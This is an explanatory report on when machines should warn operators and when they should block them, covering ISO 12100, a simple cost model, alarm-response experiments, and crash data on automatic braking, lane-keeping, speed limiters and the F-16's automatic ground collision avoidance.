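# Warnings and physical blocks in robot safety: when each works, and what each does to the operator's skill and responsibility

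## How a machine can warn, resist or block, and how to compare the three

A parking sensor beeps faster as a reversing car nears a wall. It has no effect on the car, so a driver who ignores the sound will hit the wall. Automatic emergency braking also measures the distance to obstacles, but it applies the brakes when a collision is close, even if the driver hasn't.

Designers of other machines face the same choice. An aircraft can sound an alarm when the pilot raises the nose too far, or it can push the nose down. A surgical robot can mark a boundary on the surgeon's screen or keep the tool from crossing it. A powered wheelchair can beep or stop at the top of a staircase. Here, "operator" means anyone who steers, supervises or commands such a machine, including drivers, pilots, surgeons and wheelchair users. A warning signals danger to the operator without changing what the machine does.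 A block stops, limits or replaces the operator's command.

Operators sometimes miss warnings or ignore them. Blocks sometimes come when there is no danger, and can cause accidents themselves, as when a car brakes hard on a clear road and the car close behind hits it. Over time, the choice between warning and blocking also affects how much practice operators get and how much of the blame for an accident falls on them. These effects differ between machines, but the same vocabulary and basic arithmetic apply to all of them.

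### From a beep to a locked control

A warning may be a sound, a light, a message or a shaking seat. Haptic guidance is one step stronger. It applies a force to the controls that makes a dangerous command harder to give but still possible. A steering wheel can stiffen as the car drifts towards the edge of its lane, but the driver can still cross the line by pushing harder. A block with an override is stronger again, because it stops the action unless the operator cancels the block. A car may brake by itself, for example, but release the brakes if the driver presses firmly on the accelerator. A block without an override is the strongest measure. A factory press with this kind of block cannot start while its guard is open, and the worker has no button to bypass it.

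Purely mechanical safeguards cover a similar range. *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft from the International Organization for Standardization, defines an "impeding device" as an obstacle, such as a low barrier or rail, that makes someone less likely to reach a danger zone but doesn't fully prevent it. A "limiting device" keeps the machine from exceeding a set limit of space, pressure, speed or load.

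How strong a measure is depends on the operator as well as the design. A resisting force that a healthy adult barely notices may act as a block for someone with weak arms. An override that takes three seconds to work is of little use to a driver at 100 km/h, who covers more than 80 metres in that time.

### Soft and hard limits

Engineers often describe these measures as soft or hard. A soft constraint is a limit that a person or machine can cross, but with a penalty. A hard constraint is a limit that the system is built never to cross, whatever command it receives. The terms cause confusion because they apply both to the commands an operator may give and to the movements a machine may choose for itself.

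Warnings and resisting forces are soft constraints on an operator's commands. A block with an override is also soft, because the operator can deliberately get past it. Only a block without an override is a hard constraint. One way to build such a block is with a safety filter, which is software that checks each command before the machine carries it out and changes any that would lead to harm.

A robot that moves by itself has no operator's command to check at each moment, so the constraints apply to its planner, the software that compares possible movements and picks one. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the planner's scoring, and a hard constraint removes some movements from the comparison. Suppose a robot arm can take a 10-second route that passes 20 centimetres from a worker or a 14-second route that stays a metre away. The planner adds a penalty to the seconds for any route that comes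 within half a metre of a person, then takes the route with the lowest total. The short route wins if the penalty is 3 (13 against 14), and the long route wins if it is 5 (15 against 14). But if a pallet then lengthens the long route to 20 seconds, the arm goes back to passing close to the worker, because 15 is less than 20. A hard constraint would rule out the close route however long the alternative took, and if no other route remained, the arm would wait.

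Lasota, Fong and Shah (2017), in *A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, make a related distinction between safety through control and safety through motion planning. Control methods include capping a robot's speed or energy, defining safety regions and tracking its distance from people. Planning methods choose the robot's path based partly on that distance or on the direction of a person's gaze. One robot can use both. Lasota and colleagues imagine a factory robot with a sharp cutting tool that stops whenever a worker comes too close. The stop prevents injury, but working beside the robot can still be stressful. If the planner also penalized closeness, the tool would stay further away to begin with, and the hard stop would remain as a backup.

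A "hard" limit is hard by design, but that guarantees less about the outcome than it seems to. A limit on driving into obstacles applies only to obstacles that the sensors detect. If the sensors miss one obstacle in twenty, the machine will hit some of those they miss, even though the limit is working as designed.

### The order of measures in ISO 12100

ISO 12100, the basic international standard for machinery safety, sets out a general rule for choosing among protective measures. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) is an identical national edition of the 2010 text. The designer first lists a machine's hazards and estimates the risk from each, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, and then works through three steps in a fixed order.

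Safe design comes first. It removes or reduces the hazard through the shape, speed or force of the machine itself. For example, the gap between two moving parts can be wide enough for a hand to pass through unharmed or too narrow for a hand to enter. If that is not enough, the designer adds guards and protective devices, such as a light curtain that stops a press when an arm breaks the beam. The designer then addresses any remaining risk through "information for use", which includes the manual, the training requirements, and the signs, lights and sirens on the machine. Blocks therefore belong mainly to the second step and warnings to the third, and a designer may not substitute a warning for a practicable block.

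This is because protection built into the machine's design is likely to keep working, whereas guards can break and people can defeat them. Information "may not be followed", and a warning protects people only if someone acts on it. Designers must therefore treat measures that depend on attention, correct behaviour, skill or training as less reliable than proven technical ones.

The same text contains a good deal of caution about blocks. People have an incentive to bypass a safeguard that slows production, is awkward to use or seems unsuited to its job, so guards should interfere with the work as little as possible. An emergency stop should halt the dangerous process as quickly as it can without creating further hazards, and where it cannot do so, the designer should ask whether an emergency stop is the best solution at all. That clause recognises what one may call a mistaken block: a block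 that a false alarm triggers, or one that is itself more dangerous than the command it stopped. (A false alarm is a detection of danger where there is none.)

Cranes and mobile machines have their own rule because they need continuous control by a person. If an operator's error could create a hazard, the designer must fit devices that keep the machine within set limits, particularly where the operator cannot see the danger zone or does not know the speed, load or angle. An automatic measure that takes control away from the operator should come after or together with a warning so that the operator can respond, which makes warning and block two stages of one sequence. For machines that might tip over, the list of suitable measures likewise includes both load limiters and alarms that sound as the tipping limit approaches.

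A warning signal must also come before the dangerous event, be unambiguous, and differ clearly from every other signal in use. A sign that reads only "Danger" is not allowed. Designers should beware of "sensorial saturation", in which people face so many lights and sounds that they end up disabling the warning devices.

ISO is revising the standard and plans to publish the new version in April 2027. Voting on a second draft closed in December 2025. The draft extends the scope to machines that use artificial intelligence, and under it designers should consider systems whose behaviour changes by itself over time, but it keeps safe design, safeguards and information in the same order. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) makes that order a legal requirement for manufacturers.

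This ranking suits a press, which is harmless once it stops. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a car on a motorway can only sometimes stop safely. For such machines, a block carries its own risks, which a designer has to weigh against the risks of relying on the operator.

### A model of the choice

Consider a machine with one detector, which can trigger either a warning or a block. The same kind of situation comes up again and again, such as a car closing on an object ahead. Seven quantities describe it:

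- p, the probability that the situation is dangerous;
- s, the detection rate, or the share of dangerous situations that the detector catches;
- f, the false-alarm rate, or the share of safe situations in which the detector goes off anyway;
- c, the heeding rate, or the share of correct warnings on which the operator acts in time;
- H, the cost of the harm;
- B, the cost of a mistaken block;
- N, the cost of a needless warning, including any needless reaction to it.

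With a warning, harm follows when the detector misses the danger, and also when it catches the danger but the operator does not act. False alarms cost N each. The average cost per situation is

p·(1−s)·H + p·s·(1−c)·H + (1−p)·f·N.

With a block, harm follows only when the detector misses the danger, and false alarms cost B each:

p·(1−s)·H + (1−p)·f·B.

The missed dangers are the same in both cases and cancel out. Blocking costs less than warning when

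p·s·(1−c)·H > (1−p)·f·(B−N).

The left side is the harm that correct warnings fail to prevent because nobody acts on them, and the right side is the extra harm that false alarms do when they interrupt the machine instead of making a noise.

An invented example compares warning with blocking. Suppose 1 situation in 10,000 is dangerous, and the detector goes off in 95% of dangerous situations and 1% of safe ones. Suppose also that operators heed 60% of correct warnings and that each harm is a loss of 1,000,000 units. Out of a million situations, 100 are dangerous, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also goes off in 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. If it triggers a warning, operators act on 57 of the 95 correct warnings, which leaves 38 harms that a block would have prevented, a loss of 38 million units. If it triggers a block, all 9,999 false alarms become mistaken blocks. Blocking is therefore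 better only if the loss from a mistaken block exceeds the loss from a needless warning by less than about 3,800 units (38 million divided by 9,999).

That is under 0.4% of the cost of the harm. Suppose the main danger of a mistaken block is that it sometimes causes an accident as bad as the one it guards against. If more than about one in 263 mistaken blocks does so, the warning is the better choice, even though operators ignore four in ten true warnings.

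The model makes strong assumptions, chiefly that a heeded warning or a correct block always averts the harm. In practice, a driver may brake too late, and automatic braking may only soften the impact. If a heeded warning averts the harm in a share a of cases and a correct block does so in a share b, the term (1−c) becomes (b−a·c). If heeded warnings always work and correct blocks work 80% of the time, the limit in the example falls from 3,800 to 1,900. If correct blocks instead work less than 60% of the time, the warning is the better choice whenever a mistaken block is worse than a needless warning.

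The model also assumes that the warning and the block use the same detector and trigger at the same moment, though real designs need not. A warning has to come early enough for a person to react, while a block can wait until the danger is clearer, so it may produce fewer false alarms. Suppose waiting cuts the block's false-alarm rate to 0.1%, while the warning's stays at 1% and the detection rate doesn't change. Blocking is then at least as good as warning as long as a mistaken block costs no more than about 38,000 plus ten times the cost of a needless warning. But waiting is harmful if it leaves the brakes too little road to stop in.

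In the model, operators also never notice a danger without the warning, which makes ignored warnings look worse than they are. The model covers only single situations, so it leaves out how months of corrections by the machine affect an operator's skill.

Intermediate measures fit into the same arithmetic. Haptic guidance acts like a warning with a different heeding rate and a different nuisance cost. If it raises the heeding rate to c′ and the cost of each false alarm to N′, it beats an ordinary warning when p·s·(c′−c)·H exceeds (1−p)·f·(N′−N). An override changes the calculation for a block. Suppose operators cancel a share v of mistaken blocks, so that each of those costs no more than a needless warning, but also wrongly cancel a share w of correct ones. Blocking with an override then beats warning when

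p·s·(1−c−w)·H > (1−p)·f·(1−v)·(B−N).

If operators in the example cancelled half of the mistaken blocks and a tenth of the correct ones, the limit would rise from 3,800 to 5,700. So an override helps if operators can tell mistaken blocks from correct ones accurately and quickly enough.

### False alarms and the heeding rate

The example's weakest point is that it treats the heeding rate as fixed. The detector catches 95% of dangers and is wrong in only 1% of safe situations, yet of the 10,094 warnings it gives in a million situations, only 95 are true, fewer than 1 in 100. Danger is so rare that even a small error rate in safe situations produces far more false warnings than true ones. Making the detector more sensitive, to catch the remaining dangers, usually lowers the share of warnings that are true. If the detection rate rose to 99% and the false-alarm rate to 5%, the detector would catch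 4 more dangers per million situations but give about 40,000 more false alarms, and roughly 1 warning in 500 would be true.

People notice how often an alarm is true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none of them.

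A later series of experiments in Berlin tested a wider range. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) put 56 students in charge of a simulated chemical plant. The students did mental arithmetic to order supplies while watching an alarm that checked containers of the finished product. The alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and also went off for 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers across five groups, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. Each student practised on 100 containers with feedback, saw the alarm's actual figures, and then judged 200 more, with five seconds for each.

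In the second half of the test, students answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were true. Individual students responded differently to the less reliable alarms. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half of the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all.

Ignoring the alarms was sensible in that experiment. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, whether the mistake was to pass a faulty container or to rework a good one. A student whose alarms were mostly false therefore scored best by ignoring them, which also left more time for the arithmetic. With real dangers, the two kinds of mistake are seldom equally harmful. In the invented example, less than 1% of warnings are true, but the harm is so large that the expected loss per warning is about 9,400,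 and heeding a warning is worthwhile if doing so loses less than that. Drivers and pilots may not see it that way, since most of them will experience many false alarms and never the accident. The lowest share of true alarms in the Berlin tests was also ten times the share in the example, so the 16% is a rough guide at best.

The model can still include it. The table shows how much worse a mistaken block can be than a needless warning before warning becomes the better choice. The detection rate and the severity of harm are the same as before.

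| Danger and false-alarm rate | Warnings that are true | 16% heeded | 60% heeded | 95% heeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000; 1% | 0.9% | 8,000 | 3,800 | 475 |
| 1 in 10,000; 0.1% | 8.7% | 80,000 | 38,000 | 4,750 |
| 1 in 100; 1% | 49% | 806,000 | 384,000 | 48,000 |

False alarms count against both blocks and warnings, because they make blocks stop operators needlessly and teach operators to ignore warnings. If the share of warnings that operators heed drops from 60% to 16%, the case for a block gets only about twice as strong. Cutting false alarms tenfold would make it ten times as strong if operators heeded the same share of warnings. They would probably heed more, because the warnings would be more reliable, and the block would lose some of that advantage.

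Letting operators check alarms also raises the heeding rate. In their second experiment, with 80 students, Manzey and colleagues added a display that showed for certain whether a container was faulty and took about eight seconds to open and read. The habit of ignoring alarms almost vanished. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, students checked most of them and made the right decision after 98% of alarms. When 70% of alarms were true, that figure was only 82%, because more students trusted the alarm without checking. Checking reduced the amount of other work they did. The groups with mostly unreliable alarms completed about 61 supply orders, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. When a third experiment lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, only 3 of 60 students ignored most alarms. In the fourth experiment, extra workload from another task did affect how students responded.

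A chemical plant operator can often take eight seconds to look at a second display. A driver approaching a stopped lorry at 100 km/h would travel more than 220 metres in that time, and so has to act on the warning sound alone.

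## Cars that warn of a collision and cars that brake

Forward collision warning uses a camera, a radar or both to track the vehicle ahead. When the software predicts a crash, the car beeps, flashes a light or shakes the seat. Automatic emergency braking, which acts as the block, uses the same kind of sensor data. Most cars that brake also warn first, so crash studies usually compare a warning alone with a warning plus automatic braking.

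### How early each one has to act

Suppose a driver takes 1.5 seconds to press the brake after a warning, and the car then slows by 8 metres per second every second, roughly what ordinary tyres allow on a dry road. At an initial speed of v metres per second, the car travels 1.5v metres before the driver brakes and another v²/16 metres before it stops. At 50 km/h, the warning must therefore come at least 33 metres from a stopped car, or 2.4 seconds before the moving car would hit it. Automatic braking can start as late as 12 metres away, or 0.9 seconds before impact. At 100 km/h, the distances are 90 metres for the warning and 48 metres for automatic braking.

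In that extra second and a half, the car ahead may turn off, or a driver who had already seen it may brake, making the warning unnecessary.

The driver may also steer round the obstacle. Moving two metres sideways takes roughly 0.9 seconds at any speed, if the tyres can push the car sideways at 5 m/s². At 50 km/h or less, the car has little chance of swerving clear by the last moment when braking can still prevent a crash, so the software can wait until a crash is nearly certain before it brakes. At 100 km/h, the brakes must come on 1.7 seconds before impact to stop the car in time, when the driver still has 0.8 seconds to start swerving. Software that brakes at that point will sometimes brake for someone who was about to change lanes. If it waits until one second before impact, it will brake unnecessarily less often, but the car will hit the obstacle at about 65 km/h.

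### Crash rates with a warning and with brakes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made the first estimates from US police reports. Its *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) covers 22 states from 2010 to 2014 and counts crashes in which an Acura, Honda, Mercedes-Benz, Subaru or Volvo ran into the vehicle ahead. Buyers of these cars could pay extra for a warning, or for a warning with automatic braking. Compared with the same models without either, cars with the warning alone had 23% fewer of these crashes, and cars with both had 39% fewer.

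Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, added Fiat Chrysler's cars and another year of data from some states, and raised the estimated reductions to 27% and 50%.

Cicchino also studied a block with no warning, Volvo's City Safety, which braked at speeds up to 19 mph (31 km/h). Cars with it had 43% fewer rear-end crashes. City Safety was standard equipment, so Cicchino had to compare these Volvos with other makers' luxury cars, and other differences between the cars may explain some of the 43%. Even so, a brake that worked only at low speed seems to have prevented more crashes than a warning did. In the first analysis, its effect was largest on roads with limits of 40 to 45 mph, well above its working range. Such roads have many traffic lights, where cars slow down and bunch up.

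*Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert* (Cicchino, 2018) covers Buicks, Cadillacs, Chevrolets and GMCs from 2013 to 2015. A green light shows that the system has found a vehicle ahead, and it turns amber if the gap gets too short. When a crash is imminent, a red light flashes and the driver hears eight beeps or feels five pulses from the seat. Cars that only warned had 17% fewer rear-end crashes than cars with neither system, and cars that also braked had 43% fewer.

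However, the two groups had different sensors. The cars that only warned used a camera with a range of 60 metres, and their system worked only above 40 km/h. The cars that braked used radar with a range of about 110 metres, and their brakes worked even at very low speeds. By the calculation above, a driver approaching a stopped car at 100 km/h would have 0.4 seconds to react to a warning at 60 metres and 2.2 seconds at 110. The radar may therefore explain part of the gap between 17% and 43%, because it allows earlier warnings as well as braking.

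The gap was even wider for reversing crashes. In a separate study of General Motors cars, Cicchino found 42% fewer of these crashes with a parking sensor and a rear camera, and 78% fewer when the car could also brake by itself.

### Who pays for the option

None of these studies assigned cars to drivers at random. People who pay extra for a safety system may be careful drivers anyway, so the benefit attributed to the system may be partly due to their driving.

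In the General Motors data, cars with neither system had 5.93 rear-end crashes per 1,000 insured years, cars that only warned had 4.23, and cars that also braked had 2.88. These raw rates imply reductions of 29% and 51%. The reductions fell to 17% and 43% after Cicchino adjusted for the driver's age, gender, marital status and insurance risk, where the owner kept the car, and the car's model and headlights. Habits that insurance files don't record, such as how closely someone follows other cars, may still affect the adjusted figures. The effect could go either way, since people who know they are inattentive may be keener to buy a warning system.

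The braking group was also small, with 236 rear-end crashes, so the 95% confidence interval for the 43% estimate runs from 25% to 57%. And carmakers tend to sell options in packages. Nearly all the cars with optional systems in the first IIHS study also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead and may have prevented some crashes by itself.

### Evidence from 98 million cars

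Larger samples reduce statistical uncertainty. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) pools records from carmakers and from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Aukema, Berman and colleagues used PARTS data on 47 million vehicles and found 16% fewer rear-end crashes with a warning alone and 49% fewer with a warning and automatic braking. The table compares these results with those from IIHS and adds figures for crashes that injured someone.

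| Study | Warning alone, all crashes | Warning alone, injury crashes | With braking, all crashes | With braking, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, first estimates | 23% | 6% (not significant) | 39% | 42% |
| Cicchino, revised estimates | 27% | 20% | 50% | 56% |
| Cicchino, General Motors | 17% | 30% | 43% | 64% |
| Aukema and colleagues | 16% | 19% | 49% | 53% |

Adding automatic braking prevented between a fifth and two-fifths of the crashes that still happened with a warning alone. In those crashes, the warning came too late or the driver did not act on it.

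PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* (2025) extends the data to 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states. Cars with automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often. The reduction was 46% for 2015–2017 models and 52% for 2021–2023 models, so the technology has improved. The reduction shrank by about 4 percentage points for every extra 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight. For crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, it was only 9%.

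This newer study has no figure for warnings alone, because too few recent cars have a warning without automatic braking. Cars with neither are also becoming rare. Automatic braking was on 4% of 2015 models and 94% of 2023 models, according to Collision Repair Mag. For the newest models, PARTS therefore had to assume that other safety improvements continued at the same pace as in earlier years, and the 52% depends on that assumption.

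PARTS also lacks data on how far each car travelled. It instead counts the crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, assuming that the car's own safety system does not affect them. If cars with automatic braking cause half as many crashes for each time they are hit from behind as cars without it, the estimated reduction is 50%.

Cicchino's 2017 figures, which use insured years instead, cast some doubt on that assumption. Other vehicles ran into cars with warning and braking 20% more often than into the same models without them, but into cars with only a warning 13% less often. If the systems caused both differences, and the differences also held in the PARTS data, correcting for them would lower the reduction for braking from 49% to 39% and raise the reduction for warnings from 16% to 27%. The reduction for braking would still be larger, but by 12 percentage points instead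 of 33. If the differences instead reflect where and how the buyers drive, PARTS is right to adjust for them. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) cites comparisons using mileage in support of its method.

That second report also gives a reduction of 55% for rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 42% for those with serious or fatal ones. Automatic braking therefore prevents crashes that injure people as well as minor ones, though it seems to help less with the worst crashes.

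IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study by its sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute, of insurance claims for Mazdas from 2015 to 2023. Cars with only automatic front braking and a collision warning had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Cars with the fullest package, which also included lane-keeping and automatic braking in reverse, had 39% fewer. The 13% is much lower than the PARTS figure partly because these claims cover many accidents besides running into the car ahead. Every package included both a warning and automatic braking, so the study cannot separate their effects.

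### False braking and the US rule

Automatic brakes sometimes come on for no reason, which drivers call phantom braking. The 20% rise in crashes from behind may partly reflect this, but it doesn't measure false braking, since a car that brakes hard for a real obstacle can also surprise the driver behind. Even if false braking caused the whole rise, the brakes would still prevent more crashes than they cause. Each two-car rear-end crash has one striking and one struck car, so for every 100 crashes of each kind, Cicchino's estimates imply 50 fewer in which the car with automatic brakes hits the one ahead and 20 more in which it is hit from behind. The extra crashes should become rarer as more of the cars behind get automatic brakes.

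The General Motors figures allow a rough estimate of how much false braking is tolerable. Cars with neither system had about 6 rear-end crashes per 1,000 insured years. Raising the reduction in crashes from 17% to 43% prevents another 1.5 crashes per 1,000 insured years, or about one every 650 years. If each car braked falsely once in ten years, there would be 65 false brakings for each extra crash prevented. Braking would then be the better choice unless more than one in 65 false brakings caused an equally bad crash. If each car braked falsely once a year, the limit would be one in 650.

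Engineers have sometimes decided that the risk of erratic stops was too high and disabled emergency braking. Uber had done this on the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

The same worry now affects US law. In May 2024, NHTSA issued a standard that requires both a warning and automatic braking on all new cars and light trucks. According to Harris, Cheatum and Brown's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians, whom it must detect both by day and in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. Carmakers asked for changes, but the revision in Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) mostly clarified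 the warning's lights and sounds. The president of the carmakers' trade group said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The group sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency's announcement is titled *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the proposal is still open for comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the change. In the agency's preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. Timing is also hardest at high speed, because the brakes must come on while the driver could still swerve. NHTSA has asked for data on false braking and on the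 dangers of unexpected braking. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) reported that the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay".

### Lane warnings, lane-keeping and the off switch

A lane-departure warning beeps or vibrates as the car drifts out of its lane. Lane-keeping adds a force on the steering wheel that nudges the car back. Some cars also have lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of the lane. Lane-keeping was on 86.3% of 2023 models in the United States, and the European Union (EU) has required it on all new cars since July 2024, according to *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025).

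Lane systems have much smaller benefits than automatic braking. In PARTS's January 2025 study, cars with only a lane warning had 2% fewer crashes in which a single vehicle left the road, a difference that could be due to chance. Cars that also had lane-keeping had 5% fewer, and those with lane centring as well had 4% fewer. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the later PARTS report found reductions of about 9% with lane-keeping and 11% with centring added, but the warning alone still had no significant effect.

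These results depend heavily on statistical adjustment. PARTS counted 31,408 road-departure crashes and 202,283 struck-from-behind crashes among cars with lane warning and lane-keeping, against 133,761 and 586,899 among cars with no lane system. The ratio of road-departure to struck-from-behind crashes was therefore 32% lower in the equipped cars. After PARTS adjusted for the age of the car, the driver, the road and other factors, the reduction was 5%. Earlier studies of lane warnings reported reductions of 11% to 21%, and different adjustments may explain some of the difference from the PARTS result.

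Drivers can also switch the systems off. A lane warning may sound when someone crosses a line on purpose without signalling, and a driver who hears it several times a day has a reason to switch it off. PARTS suggests that this may partly explain the low figures, especially for older models, but it knows only which systems the factory installed, not which were on at the time of the crash. If half of drivers had switched lane-keeping off, the measured 5% would mean a 10% reduction for those who left it on. The comparison between warning and lane-keeping could also be skewed if drivers switch one off more often than the other. PARTS hopes to fill this gap with data that cars transmit while driving.

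Switching off is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lane systems need visible lane markings, and most don't work at low speeds. The police reports do not record the state of the markings, so PARTS could not exclude crashes where the markings weren't visible.

### Speed limits that the car enforces

Speed assistance compares the car's speed with the legal limit, which it reads from road signs or a digital map. An advisory version displays the limit or sounds an alert, while a limiting version stops the car from accelerating past the limit.

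A warning can help a driver who has missed a sign or sped up without noticing. It gives no new information to someone who is speeding on purpose, so that driver may ignore nearly every warning, however accurate the system is. Limiting the car's speed should therefore have its greatest advantage over a warning with deliberate speeders, who are also the most likely to switch the limiter off if they can.

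The EU has left that choice to the driver. Its rules have required speed assistance on every new car since July 2024 but let carmakers choose among a sound, a vibration, resistance in the accelerator pedal and automatic speed control. The driver must be able to exceed the limit and switch off the system, which turns back on the next time the car starts. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for stricter rules, prefers systems that cut engine power at the limit until the driver presses the pedal harder. ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* calls these the most effective and appreciated type.

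Data that could test this view should now exist. An EU regulation required national authorities to send the European Commission regular figures for two years from July 2024 (EUR-Lex, 2023). These include how long drivers leave the system on before switching it off, and some of the data must distinguish between the four types. The EU will review its vehicle safety standards in 2027, according to ETSC (2026).

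When New York City fitted speed assistance to some of its own vehicles, speeding by their drivers fell by 64%, according to Nolo's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Laws*. These drivers were working and knew that the vehicle belonged to their employer, so the effect on other drivers may differ. The figure also doesn't measure how much an advisory system would have reduced speeding among the same drivers.

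In the United States, speed limiters are becoming a penalty for individual drivers. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have put speed assistance in every new car, according to BGR's *Multiple US States Are Considering Mandating Speed-Limiting Devices*. Laws aimed at repeat or extreme speeders have done better. Families for Safe Streets, which campaigns for these laws, lists nine jurisdictions that have them in *A Record-Breaking Year* (2026): the District of Columbia, Virginia, Washington, Arizona, Georgia, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland and New York. The group argues that other penalties depend on cooperation, and estimates that 75% of drivers with suspended licences keep driving.

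The trigger for the penalty varies by state. In Illinois, it is two offences within a year, according to Miletich's *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers*. New York's law applies to vehicles with at least 16 speed-camera tickets in a year, and Families for Safe Streets expects it to cover about 10,000 drivers annually. Washington's law takes effect in January 2029 and will let drivers override the limiter three times a month, Land Line reports.

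Virginia's programme, the first to operate statewide, began on 1 July 2026 and covers people convicted of driving at more than 100 mph. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Will Require Speed Limiting Devices on Reckless Drivers’ Cars* (2025) says the speed-limiting device is mandatory for them, while WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* says judges may order it. At a demonstration, the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor, and the car sounded an alarm but stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another.

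*States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026) reports that about 100 drivers had the speed limiter by November. Offenders who can choose between the limiter and a licence that only lets them commute tend to take the limiter. They must fit it to every car they have permission to drive, and they can be jailed for tampering with it. An override allows an extra 5 mph for 30 seconds, twice each time the car starts. Each use gains only about 67 metres on a car travelling at the limit. The limiter cannot apply the brakes, so a car can still exceed the limit going downhill.

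The small override becomes a problem when the device uses the wrong speed limit. Some drivers report that it locates them on the wrong road. Hurd gives the example of a 65 mph highway beside a 35 mph street. If the device applied the street's limit, a driver joining the highway could not accelerate past 35 mph, or 40 mph with the override, among cars doing 65.

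## Aircraft that take control from the pilot

When a US Air Force F-16 fighter is about to hit the ground, software takes over the controls, flies the aircraft clear and hands it back. Automatic car brakes can work the same way, and they interrupt the driver least when they wait until a crash is almost certain. The software's makers say it has saved at least 13 pilots. Some airliners also have software that can push the nose down against the pilot's wishes. On several flights, that software reacted to a danger that did not exist, and two of those flights, in 2018 and 2019, ended in crashes that killed 346 people.

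### Why warnings failed in the F-16

Controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports 34 such crashes and 24 deaths in US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004. Typically, the pilot was concentrating on a target, had lost track of which way was up, or had blacked out in a hard turn.

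Over the years, engineers gave the F-16 six warning systems against this. Amy Burns, who ran the collision-avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told the magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed.

One reason was false alarms. A fighter pilot attacking a ground target dives toward the ground on purpose, and a warning early enough to give the pilot comfortable time to react will go off in many of these dives. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reported that pilots soon learned to "tune out" the warnings or switched the systems off. The students in Berlin similarly ignored alarms that were mostly false.

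But an unconscious pilot cannot heed even a perfectly accurate warning. Pilots measure the force of a turn in g, or multiples of their normal weight, and at 8 or 9 g the blood drains from the brain. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a fatal crash in April 2018 describes how a pilot in the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, reached 8.56 g while pulling through a half-loop and passed out. The pilot made no deliberate movement of the controls for about five seconds, then resumed about one second before the aircraft hit the ground.

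Engineers had an automatic alternative working by the early 1990s, but the Air Force stopped the programme. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes the programme's revival. In 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the data behind the decision to stop it and found that they lacked "denominators", the flying hours needed to turn numbers of crashes into rates. After adding the hours, Mapes concluded that most deaths in fighters and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. Mapes estimated that each dollar spent on automatic recovery would save 65 dollars' worth of aircraft.

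### How the automatic recovery works

The Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to its F-16s in September 2014. Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of ground heights. In flight, the system locates the aircraft on that map using GPS and inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's movements. The software scans the terrain ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest points. It also continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment.

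As long as the path stays above the profile, the software does not intervene. When the two are about to meet, arrow-shaped marks converge on the pilot's display and a warning sounds. If the pilot does nothing, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground, and then returns control to the pilot.

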